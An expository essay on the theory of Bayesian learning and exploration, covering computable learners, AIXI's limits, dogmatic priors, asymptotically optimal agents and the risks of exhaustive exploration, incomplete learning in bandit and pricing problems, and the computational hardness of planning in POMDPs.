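The diagonal argument leaves open how much a computable learner can achieve. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot counts a sequence as learned if the learner eventually stops making mistakes about it. No computable learner can learn every computable sequence in this sense, even if it is allowed to sometimes give no answer.

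In 1975, Karlis Podnieks described a learner that succeeds on every computable sequence, if success only requires the rate of mistakes to fall to zero. After *n* observations, it searches the first log₂ *n* programs for one that reproduces all the data and predicts the next outcome. It drops a program after one wrong prediction, so it makes at most about 20 mistakes in the first million observations. But it can go a long time without making a prediction. If the true program is number 30 on the list, the learner may not predict reliably until it has about a billion observations. On some data it searches forever, so Putnam's construction doesn't work against it, because the construction needs the learner's prediction before it can continue.

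Belot proves that a computable Bayesian can match the guesses of any computable learner. The Bayesian's probability for the next outcome starts at 1/2 and moves slightly towards the learner's guess if the learner makes one. The longer the guess takes, the smaller the move. This makes the probability computable to any accuracy even if the learner never makes a guess.

Such a Bayesian is right about as many things as the learner it copies, but it is rarely confident. Belot shows that this lack of confidence is partly unavoidable. A computable Bayesian that becomes confident of its predictions can learn only what some always-answering program could learn. If it learns more than that, its forecasts on some sequences will keep returning close to 1/2, no matter how much data it has. For some of the classes it could then learn, its prior also can't give probability 1 to the computable sequences,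 even if the agent knows for certain that a program is producing the data.

This is a serious problem for an agent that maximises expected utility, because its choices depend on how probable it thinks each outcome is, not only on which it thinks is likelier. Suppose it can take a guaranteed payoff of 0.55 or bet on the next outcome for a payoff of 1 if it guesses correctly. If it always gives its guess a probability of 0.501, it will always take the guaranteed payoff, even if every guess is right.

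### Small worlds

Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave Bayesian decision theory its best-known axioms, but he didn't think people should apply the theory to everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to consider every possible plan for the rest of their life and choose one now, which Savage thought ridiculous. He restricted the theory to small worlds, which are problems simple enough for someone to think through all the possibilities in advance.

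In his 2009 book *Rational Decisions*, the economist Ken Binmore uses this restriction to argue against treating Bayes' rule as a general solution to the problem of learning. In a small world, a person can ask how they would react to each possible piece of evidence and adjust their prior until the answers are consistent. In a large world, evidence can show that every model on their list was wrong. Bayes' rule cannot help then, because it only moves weight between models already on the list.

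The universal mixture includes every computable model, so if the world is computable, the true model is on the list from the start. But looking before you leap, in Savage's sense, means choosing a plan in advance for every contingency, and nobody can do that with a prior they can't compute. The mixture therefore answers Binmore's objection only for an ideal agent.

A middle position is for an agent to use a small world as a stand-in for a larger one. In *The Bounded Bayesian*, Laskey (2013) asks what could justify applying decision theory to the small world if the theory's axioms assume coherent beliefs about the large one. Laskey's agent has a large collection of models but can look at only two at a time. It makes forecasts with its current model, compares that model with an alternative, and switches if the alternative has the higher posterior weight. For example, a newcomer might assume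 that restaurants have fixed success rates, then switch to a model in which one has a new chef if that model explains the recent meals better.

If the collection is finite, one of its models is correct, and the search keeps returning to every model, the agent's forecasts converge on the correct forecasts. The agent can therefore end up with the same forecasts as the full mixture without computing it. But the result doesn't establish how long this takes, and the agent has to test each new model against the entire past record. The result also assumes that the correct model is in the collection, which Binmore doubts.

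### The agent missing from its own models

AIXI's prior covers only environments that a program can describe. No program can describe AIXI, so the prior leaves out any world that contains it. This is not a problem in the standard set-up, because the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike's thesis accepts this separation as accurate for a program playing chess, but notes that real agents are part of the world and are computed by it.

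AIXI's mixture contains no exact model of a cook who predicts what AIXI will order and shops accordingly. Such a model would have to compute AIXI's policy, which is incomputable, and the mixture contains only computable models. For the same reason, AIXI can't have an exact model of another AIXI.

Making the agent computable doesn't remove the problem of size. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a finite pattern inside a world that can run any computation, so the world is larger than the agent however large the agent is. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

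Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI's hypotheses don't include AIXI itself. They regard the 2025 work of Meulemans and colleagues as a solution because it uses a class of environments that can include universal agents. This would fix the omission, but the agent would still be uncomputable.

### Whether an unattainable ideal can guide practice

Abram Demski's 2018 post *Embedded World-Models* is about agents that are smaller than the world they are part of. Commenters argued at length about whether theories like Solomonoff's are useful to such agents. One argued that they aren't, because the ideal rule searches through all the strategies that someone could actually run and follows the best, but can't be run itself. Anyone who builds an agent builds one of the runnable strategies. If averaging over models is a good idea and a computer can do it, one of those strategies already does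 it. The commenter concluded that the ideal theory describes only the further advantage of doing it uncomputably, which no one can have.

The commenter also objected to calling good strategies approximations of the ideal. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consulted every player in the world and weighted their advice by past results, but the strong player doesn't choose moves that way.

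Another commenter replied with a different chess example. Perfect play means searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, which is infeasible. But searching a few moves ahead and then estimating who is winning works well, and it is plainly a cut-down version of the perfect method. The critic answered that an ideal can have many cut-down versions, and being cut down from an ideal doesn't explain why one of them is good. For example, many series converge on π, but ten terms of Leibniz's give 3.04, while ten terms of Nilakantha's give 3.1418.

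Knowing the Bayesian ideal isn't enough to tell which shortcuts are safe. That takes separate knowledge of the problem, which people sometimes have. For bandits with independent arms, the Gittins index theorem turns the Bayesian ideal into a usable method, but nobody has a comparable theorem for the universal mixture.

Genewein and colleagues defend AIXI as a standard because they consider it the strongest known theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. They compare it to thermodynamics, which is useful even though it doesn't explain how to build an engine. They concede that the theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI and that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing computing power for modest gains. But they suggest that training a large network to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, one that improves with scale.

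The comparison with thermodynamics is weakest in what sets the limit. A heat engine's maximum efficiency depends on two measurable temperatures. AIXI is the best possible agent in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when environments are weighted by a particular universal prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI defined with one universal prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when evaluated with another. Using AIXI as a standard therefore requires a reason for choosing the reference machine that defines the prior, and they report that no such reason is in sight.

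## Why an ideal Bayesian can stop exploring too soon

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent that follows the Bayes-optimal policy can settle permanently on the worse option. This can happen in the earlier example, with a safe arm that always gives 0.55 and an unknown arm with a flat prior, if the agent has endless pulls and a discount factor of 0.75. The unknown arm's index is 0.621, so the agent tries it first. If that pull fails, the index drops to 0.426, which is below 0.55, and the agent switches to the safe arm for good.

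Suppose the unknown arm's true success rate is 0.8. The first pull fails one time in five, and the agent then switches to the safe arm, earning an average of 0.25 less on every later pull. It can also switch later, for example after one success and two failures. Overall, it ends up on the safe arm about 27% of the time.

The agent reads the evidence correctly. After one failure, it still thinks there is a 20% chance that the unknown arm is better than the safe one. But a second try would lower its expected reward on that pull from 0.55 to 0.33, and even a success would only raise its estimate of the unknown arm to 0.5. It would need several successes to recover the lost reward, and by then the discount factor would have shrunk the gains.

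A more patient agent gives the arm more chances. But for any discount factor below 1, enough failures at the start will make the agent quit, and any arm with a success rate below 1 can produce that many failures by bad luck.

### Incomplete learning

Economists call this outcome incomplete learning. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can choose from a finite set of prices, each like an arm of a bandit. Even if the seller follows an optimal policy, they may never learn the true demand.

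Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that being able to charge any price in a range doesn't always help a seller, even though small price changes are cheap experiments. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example. The seller knows that one of two demand models is true. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* in the first model and 0.8 − 0.3*p* in the second. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so the seller learns nothing about which model is true from whether the customer buys.

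If the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3, a price of 1 also maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who looks only one customer ahead will charge 1, learn nothing about which model is true, and so keep charging 1. This brings in 0.5 per customer, while the best price would bring in about 0.54 if the first model is true and 0.53 if the second is. A seller who plans ahead could test another price, but McLennan proved that for some pairs of demand models like these, even an optimal seller who discounts future profits may converge on the uninformative price.

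Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under broad conditions an optimal agent's beliefs converge, but whether they converge on the truth depends on the problem. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (1991) also studied sellers with a wide range of possible actions. For bandits that the Gittins index solves, Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, traced incomplete learning to the discounting of future rewards.

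A Bayesian's beliefs settle because it expects new evidence to leave each probability unchanged on average. A quantity that behaves this way and must stay between 0 and 1 can't keep swinging widely forever. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, apply this to an agent with a finite list of models that includes the true one. Once its beliefs have settled, an optimal agent that discounts future rewards eventually takes only actions with the highest immediate expected reward. It therefore stops giving up immediate reward for information, whether or not it has identified the true model.

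In Francetich and Kreps's problem, the agent chooses a set of tools at each step and sees how the chosen tools perform. It could guarantee that it eventually identifies the true model by trying all the tools at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise using the set that currently looks best. This would take only 20 experiments in the first million steps, and the agent's average reward would approach that of an agent who knew the truth from the start. The optimal policy skips some of these experiments because, given the agent's beliefs by then, they would lower its expected discounted reward.

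### Environments that can change

AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal mixture, faces a harder problem than a bandit because its environment can change at any time. The usual standard for such an agent is asymptotic optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions, both based on the gap between the agent's expected discounted reward and that of an informed agent in the same position. Strong asymptotic optimality requires this gap to shrink to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

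Hutter had conjectured that AIXI met the weak version. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that it doesn't, and neither does any other Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. The proof in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, works roughly as follows, on a scale where receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1.

Suppose the newcomer's favourite restaurant gives a reward of 1/2 every evening. The only alternative is a trip that gives no reward for many evenings and then leads back to the start. Later trips are longer, so that a trip starting on evening *t* is worth at most 1/*t*. If AIXI made infinitely many of these trips, it would eventually expect almost nothing when it set out, because it learns to predict the value of its own policy. But the true environment always keeps at least its prior weight *w*, and staying at the restaurant is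 worth 1/2 there, so AIXI always expects at least *w*/2 from staying. Once it expected less than that from a trip, it would stay, so it can make only finitely many trips.

A second environment is identical until after that last trip, when the alternative starts to give the maximum reward. AIXI sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it keeps collecting 1/2 when it could get 1, and it never finds out. Orseau called this the good enough effect. The result doesn't depend on a badly chosen prior, but it shows only that AIXI fails in some environments, which may be unusual.

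### The dogmatic prior

A badly chosen prior can prevent exploration altogether. Leike and Hutter prove this with a "dogmatic prior". For any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as always eating at the same restaurant, they define an environment ν that gives the same observations and rewards as ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent does anything else, ν gives it zero reward from then on.

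The dogmatic prior gives weight 1/2 to ν and weight ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small positive number. It is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has some weight through ξ. The proof that the agent sticks to π takes three steps:

1. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the ratio of their weights, and ν keeps a posterior weight of 1/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1, this is 0.91.
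2. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise. Departing is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.091.
3. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ. As long as that value is above 0.1, following π is the only optimal choice.

This dogmatic prior can keep an agent following a policy that does worse than random guessing. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. Following π gives an average reward of 1/3, compared with 1/2 for guessing at random, but the agent keeps following π because 1/3 is well above 0.1. Similarly, with a small enough ε, a bandit player can stay forever on any arm that sometimes gives a reward.

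One objection is that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind it are unnatural. But requiring that the machine be able to run an ordinary reference machine's programs through a short interpreter would not exclude them, since about four bits are enough for ε = 0.1. An interpreter in the other direction has to include a description of π, but a policy like "always eat at the same restaurant" doesn't take many bits either. The test also depends on which machine we treat as ordinary, and that choice raises the same problem.

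Leike and Hutter also conclude that if an agent cares about rewards only up to some final step, the dogmatic prior can make any policy π the only optimal one for the agent's whole lifetime. Such an agent can face only finitely many histories, so one can choose an ε smaller than the value of following π after each of them. This works even if π is not computable, because a program can store a finite list of actions.

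They also construct a single universal prior for which every policy is optimal over a fixed lifetime. Its programs begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaging over all possible strings makes what the agent sees independent of what it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

These results concern the weakest sense in which Bayesian reasoning could capture exploratory behaviour, which is that some prior makes the behaviour optimal. Over a finite lifetime, every behaviour meets this standard, even if the prior must include every computable model.

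The problem lies in which evidence the agent collects rather than how it learns from it. Leike's thesis explains that a Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from the history of a different policy that explores enough. A Bayes-optimal agent can also succeed on its own in a finite world where it can always get from any situation to any other, provided it looks further and further ahead over time. With a fixed discount factor, though, a dogmatic prior can trap it even in such a world.

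### Whether quitting is a mistake

Stopping exploration is the right decision according to the agent's own prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns a 50% probability to this step never coming and spreads the rest over all possible steps, with less weight on later ones. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

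At the start, trying the uncertain action once and returning to the other action if there is no reward is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. Now suppose the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and trying it again is worth at most 0.455. The agent should therefore stop trying it, even though the action might start giving rewards at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable.

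This defence is only as good as the agent's prior. It applies equally to the agent with the dogmatic prior, which also does what is best by its own beliefs. In the bandit problem, the defence has independent support if the prior matches the true rates. Suppose an agent faces many unknown arms, one at a time, whose true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as its prior assumes. With the safe arm at 0.55 and a discount factor of 0.75, it will abandon 22.5% of the arms that are better than the safe one after a single pull, but it will still collect more discounted reward on average than with any other policy. Nothing similar supports the dogmatic agent's belief that trying a second restaurant leads to endless misery.

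Another reply is that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal for an agent that discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.75, rewards after the first 20 pulls account for only 0.3% of the total weight. An agent that found the better arm at pull 1,000 would be asymptotically optimal but would have gained almost nothing by its own standards. Francetich and Kreps point out that the optimal policy for a discounting agent has infinite expected undiscounted regret. They take this as a reason to be careful with methods designed to minimise undiscounted regret. In their simulations, some of those methods did badly when rewards were discounted.

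This reply explains why the agent doesn't prepare for the distant future, but at pull 1,000 the agent cares about pull 1,001 as much as it cared about the second pull at the start. If the abandoned arm's rate is 0.8, the agent is still losing 0.25 per pull, which is a large loss by its current standards. Only the agent's belief that the other arm is probably worse justifies staying with the safe arm at that point, so this reply also depends on the prior.

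Asymptotic optimality can be too lenient a standard, because it compares the agent with an informed agent in the same position. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that enters an inescapable state with terrible rewards counts as optimal from then on, since no agent could do better there.

Asymptotic optimality can also be too strict a standard, so the Bayesian agent's failure to meet it is less serious than it first appears. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Such a policy would have to stop exploring for long stretches, and the environment could then change without the agent noticing. No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak version, which can be shown with an argument like the one that proves AIXI uncomputable.

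### Agents with extra exploration

Some agents do meet a version of the standard, by exploring more than their own expected utility would justify. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and normally acts as if it were in the first one that fits everything it has seen. At step *k*, with probability 1/*k*, it starts a burst of about log *k* random actions. This adds up to only about a hundred exploratory steps in the first million. The bursts have to get longer because some discoveries take many unrewarding steps in a row. With a fixed discount factor, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

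Random actions are a wasteful way to learn. BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, instead explores to change its own beliefs as much as possible. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy until the amount it expects to learn from a period of exploration exceeds a threshold. It then spends that period on whatever it expects to be most informative. The measure of learning is information gain, which for a change in beliefs from *w* to *w*′ is

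Σ_ν *w*′(ν) log [*w*′(ν) / *w*(ν)]

Moving from 50–50 between two models to certainty about which is right gains one bit of information. If the prior has finite entropy, the total amount to learn is finite, so BayesExp explores less and less often. Its threshold for exploring also falls over time, so it never permanently ignores something it could still learn. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal as long as its planning horizon doesn't grow too quickly.

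Cohen and colleagues also describe Inq, which considers exploratory periods of many different lengths and is more likely to start one if it expects to learn more from it. With a fixed discount factor, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof because the proof covers only deterministic policies, and Inq decides at random when to explore.

Thompson sampling doesn't need a separate measure of information. It draws one model from the posterior and acts for a while as if that model were true. Leike's thesis proves that its expected gap from the optimum shrinks to zero in every environment that has positive prior weight. The true environment never loses all its posterior weight, so the agent keeps drawing it, or other models that lead to equally good actions. If the agent draws a model that predicts too much reward, it acts on that model and gets less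 than predicted. Models that predict too little lose weight when the agent acts on a better model and gets more reward than they predicted.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling with the dogmatic prior above would at first draw one model in eleven from ξ, and under some of those models the best action would be to try another restaurant. AIXI would never try one, because it averages over all the models and the predicted endless punishment dominates the average. Thompson sampling therefore lets the agent escape the dogma if it is false, but leaves the agent with zero reward for ever if it is true.

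All of these agents use Bayesian beliefs or something close to them, but each adds a rule that makes it explore even when exploring lowers its expected utility. Anyone who insists on asymptotic optimality in all computable environments therefore has to give up the claim that exploration needs no separate rule.

### The danger of trying everything

The extra exploration can be fatal. Leike and Hutter noted that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with random outcomes, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

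An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues describe this as incapacitation because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. A person who couldn't would have to be very tightly restricted.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. An agent in heaven could stop exploring and lose little reward. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without this assumption.

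The proof first shows that an agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity, if it is to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Suppose the agent tried some course of action only ten times, despite having endless opportunities to try it again. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the eleventh attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes the two environments, so it would also stop after ten attempts in the second one and miss out on that reward. It would then not be asymptotically optimal in that environment.

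Some of those courses of action are dangerous. If each attempt at one has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue. The proof for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is nearly the same, but it covers only dangers the agent can get into regularly, not ones that come up more and more rarely.

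One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough up. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he thought flying was unlikely and never tried. It still bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem's main premise is that the agent must perform well in every computable environment, however strange. An agent that could rule out in advance that jumping off roofs leads to heaven would not have to test it. The theorem doesn't establish that exploration is always dangerous, or how soon disaster would come. It still holds in a world where the agent can recover from every mistake, but no mistake there can destroy the agent. Researchers often assume such a world when they prove that a learning method works. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods designed under this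 assumption may fail catastrophically where some mistakes are permanent.

The theorem also makes the Bayesian agent's early stopping look more reasonable. An agent that stops when it expects to lose more by exploring than it would gain may miss a better option, but it can also decline experiments that aren't worth the risk. How well it judges that risk depends on its prior, and if the prior assigns too little probability to the danger, exploring could still kill the agent.

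Cohen and colleagues propose a different compromise, an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. If its planning horizon is bounded, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

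Mentee's mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must not do anything disastrous. A human mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they are too complicated or unfamiliar to think of. For the same reason, Mentee has no guarantee of finding good options that the mentor never tries, such as the best restaurant in town.

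## The cost of exact planning when the models are few

No program can compute AIXI's policy, because its prior covers every program. Exact planning can also be impractical for an agent with a much narrower prior. Suppose the newcomer is choosing among ten untried restaurants, each with a fixed chance of serving a good meal, and has a flat prior over each chance. The belief state is twenty numbers, the counts of good and bad meals at each restaurant, and each meal adds 1 to one of them. After 100 meals, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible combinations of those numbers, and solving the value equation directly means finding a value for each. A computer that found a billion values a second would need about 155,000 years.

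| Arms | Possible belief states after 100 pulls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 176,851 |
| 3 | 96,560,646 |
| 10 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

With *k* arms, the count grows roughly as the number of pulls to the power 2*k* − 1. Two arms are manageable, but each additional arm adds two to the exponent. The newcomer could save some work by ignoring which restaurant is which, since all ten start with the same prior. That divides the count by at most 3.6 million, which leaves more than 10¹⁵.

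The Gittins index avoids this by treating one arm at a time. An arm that the agent has pulled at most 100 times has only 5,151 possible records, and arms with the same prior can share one table. So a huge number of belief states doesn't by itself make a problem hard.

### Changes that break the index

The table no longer works when arms are correlated. Suppose exactly one of the ten restaurants is good, with every meal there worth 1 and every meal elsewhere worth 0. The newcomer can also skip one evening's meal to read reviews that identify the good restaurant. With a discount factor of 0.9, reading the reviews first is worth 9, while trying the restaurants one by one is worth about 6.5. But reading reviews never gives a reward itself, so its index as an arm is zero, and a newcomer who follows the index will never do it.

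If restaurants can change hands between visits, the newcomer has to track how long ago each visit was, and a restaurant can become worth another try just because time has passed. Researchers call these problems restless bandits. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that finding the best policy for them is PSPACE-hard.

Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in 1994 that when switching arms has a cost, no way of assigning an index to each arm always leads to the best policy. Suppose the newcomer's regular restaurant is worth 0.6 every evening, and a restaurant across town offers one free dinner worth 1 and nothing afterwards. If travel is free, the newcomer should take the dinner and then return, which is worth 6.4 instead of 6. If each trip across town costs 0.5, the detour is worth only 5.45, so the newcomer should stay put. But someone who is already across town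 should eat the free dinner before leaving. The right choice therefore depends on where the newcomer is as well as on the two restaurants.

### The cost of updating

An exact Bayesian has to update its beliefs and then plan with them, and either step can take a lot of computation. Updating is easy when there are few models, since it takes one multiplication per model and then a rescaling. It gets harder when the models are combinations of many facts. If a restaurant's quality depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about its staff and suppliers, there are about a trillion combinations. A Bayesian network avoids listing them all by giving the probability of each fact in terms of a few others.

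Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. His proof encodes a logical formula in a network. Each of *n* facts is independently true or false with equal probability, and a final fact is true exactly when the others satisfy the formula. The probability of the final fact is therefore the share of the 2ⁿ combinations that satisfy the formula. Calculating it reveals whether the formula has a solution, which is a standard NP-hard problem, because the probability is above zero if and only if a solution exists.

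Tossing coins many times would give a decent estimate of that probability. But a Bayesian needs probabilities given the evidence, and in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating these is NP-hard in general. Suppose a fast method could estimate them with an error always below 1/2. We use it to estimate the probability of the first fact given that the final fact is true. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true probability is above zero, so some solution makes the first fact true. Otherwise the true probability is below 1, so some solution makes it false. We fix the first fact accordingly and move on to the second. After *n* estimates, this procedure produces a solution if there is one. So unless P = NP, no fast method can be guaranteed to do much better than always answering 1/2, which is never off by more than 1/2.

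Similar counting problems arise even when the agent knows how the world works and is only checking a plan. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) gives the example of building a sand castle. Digging a moat works half the time, and building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Digging once and then building therefore succeeds with probability 3/8. The beach has four possible states, since the moat and the castle can each be present or absent, and every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number. If the problem is described only by how each action affects each feature, checking whether a fixed sequence of actions succeeds with at least a given probability is about as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

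An agent with fifty models written out in full avoids these costs, but it still has to plan.

### Planning for several models at once

The standard framework for planning with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the agent's observations may reveal only part of the current state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates it by Bayes' rule. An exploration problem fits this framework if the hidden part of the state includes which model is true. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) stress in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that the framework does not distinguish acting to change the world from acting to learn about it, since most actions do both. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes also learns that it was in a dead end.

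Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is both PSPACE-hard and in PSPACE. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) outlines the proof.

A host secretly picks one of several rules, all equally likely. A guest and a coin then take turns to settle the yes-or-no features of the meal. The guest wins as soon as the meal satisfies the host's rule, and loses if it never does. Suppose there are two possible rules:

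- The starter is hot or the main course is cold.
- The starter is cold or the main course is hot.

If the coin decides the starter first, the guest can choose a main course at the same temperature, which satisfies both rules, so the guest always wins. If the guest has to choose the starter first, the coin gives a main course at the other temperature half the time. That breaks one of the rules, and half the time the broken rule is the host's, so the guest wins with probability 3/4.

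In general, the guest can be sure of winning only with a policy that satisfies every rule however the coin lands. With many features and rules, deciding whether such a policy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Yet the guest needs only one model for each rule, perhaps fifty in all, and the host's choice never changes. The game would be easy for a guest who knew the rule, so the difficulty comes from having to choose one policy that works for all the rules.

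Finding only the best next action, instead of a complete plan, still requires solving the hard problem. Suppose there are fifty rules and the coin settles twenty features. If the guest can't be sure of winning, then at least one of the 2²⁰ coin sequences leaves at least one rule broken, and the guest loses with a probability of at least 1 in 52 million. Now suppose a win is worth 1, and the guest can take a guaranteed payoff of 1 − 10⁻⁸ instead of playing. Playing is better if the guest can be sure of winning and worse if not, so to choose correctly every time, the guest has to work out whether a win is certain.

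But a guest who always takes the guaranteed payoff gives up at most a hundred-millionth of a win. Finding the exact optimum can be hard even when a nearly optimal choice is obvious, so a proof that exact planning is hard doesn't show that planning well is hard.

In some POMDPs, even a fairly good policy is hard to find. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that, unless P = PSPACE, no fast algorithm can always find a policy within a constant factor of the best one. They conclude that designers have to choose between an algorithm that is guaranteed to be fast and one that is guaranteed to find a good policy.

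### Planning without a time limit

Some planning questions are undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold, such as 1/2.

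The proof starts from probabilistic automata, which are machines with a finite number of states that read a string one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves the machine to its next state at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. The machine accepts the string if it finishes in one of the states designated as accepting. Earlier researchers had proved that no algorithm can always tell whether there is a string that such a machine accepts with probability above 1/2.

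The reason is that a string can record every step of a program's run. The automaton has too little memory to check the record exactly, but it can use random tests that a false record is unlikely to pass. One can design these tests so that the automaton is likely to accept some string only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that answered the question about strings would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

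An automaton becomes a planning problem if each symbol is treated as an action and the automaton's state is hidden from the agent. An added "stop" action leads to the goal if the automaton is in an accepting state and to a dead end otherwise. The agent observes nothing as it acts, so its plan is a fixed string of symbols followed by "stop". The agent can reach the goal with a probability above 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts some string with a probability above 1/2.

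Even a rough answer can't always be computed. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that no algorithm can always distinguish problems where the best chance of success is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3.

Discounting lets an agent approximate the best plan by looking a limited number of steps ahead. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so an agent that plans 66 steps ahead can get within 0.01 of the best possible value. With a discount factor of 0.99, it has to plan 917 steps ahead. A computer can solve either problem in principle, because there are finitely many plans of each length. But with two actions and two observations at each step, there are already about 5 × 10³⁹ possible histories of 66 steps,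 and the problem is intractable in general.

Researchers often describe discounted problems as undecidable too, which is true of the exact question of whether the best value is above a threshold. Ties cause the difficulty, as they did for AIXI's exact choice of action, because ever closer estimates can't show that the best value exactly equals the threshold. Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent planning by an agent that discounts the future and can accept a small loss, though the time needed to plan remains an obstacle.

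### When the hidden fact never changes

In the automaton proof, the hidden state can change with every action. In many exploration problems, the agent is instead trying to learn something fixed, such as a restaurant's success rate. Raskin and Sankur study problems of this kind in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014). The agent has a finite list of environments, one of which is the true one throughout, and it can see everything except which environment is true. They give the example of doctors who want a treatment plan that works for two populations of patients but can't tell which population a patient belongs to.

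A fixed fact is easier to deal with because evidence about it accumulates. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, by Bordais and Raskin (2026), illustrates this with a card game. A deck has three cards, and either card 1 or card 2 appears twice. The player can draw and replace cards before guessing which one is duplicated. If the player starts out 75% confident that it is card 2, drawing card 2 raises this to 86% and drawing card 1 lowers it to 60%. A draw can therefore leave the player less sure, but on average each draw reduces the uncertainty. A player who starts at 50–50 needs about 21 draws on average to become 99% sure.

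Now suppose that before each draw, there is a 10% chance that the dealer secretly changes which card is duplicated. Draws then become less relevant as they get older. Even an endless run of card 2 would never make this player more than about 90% sure that card 2 is the duplicate.

Bordais and Raskin approximate the best chance of success with an algorithm that drops a model once its posterior probability is very small. Dropping the model changes the result by no more than that probability. They prove that after enough informative observations, at least one model is very likely to be improbable enough to drop. The algorithm repeats this until one model is left, then solves the remaining problem quickly as an ordinary Markov decision process.

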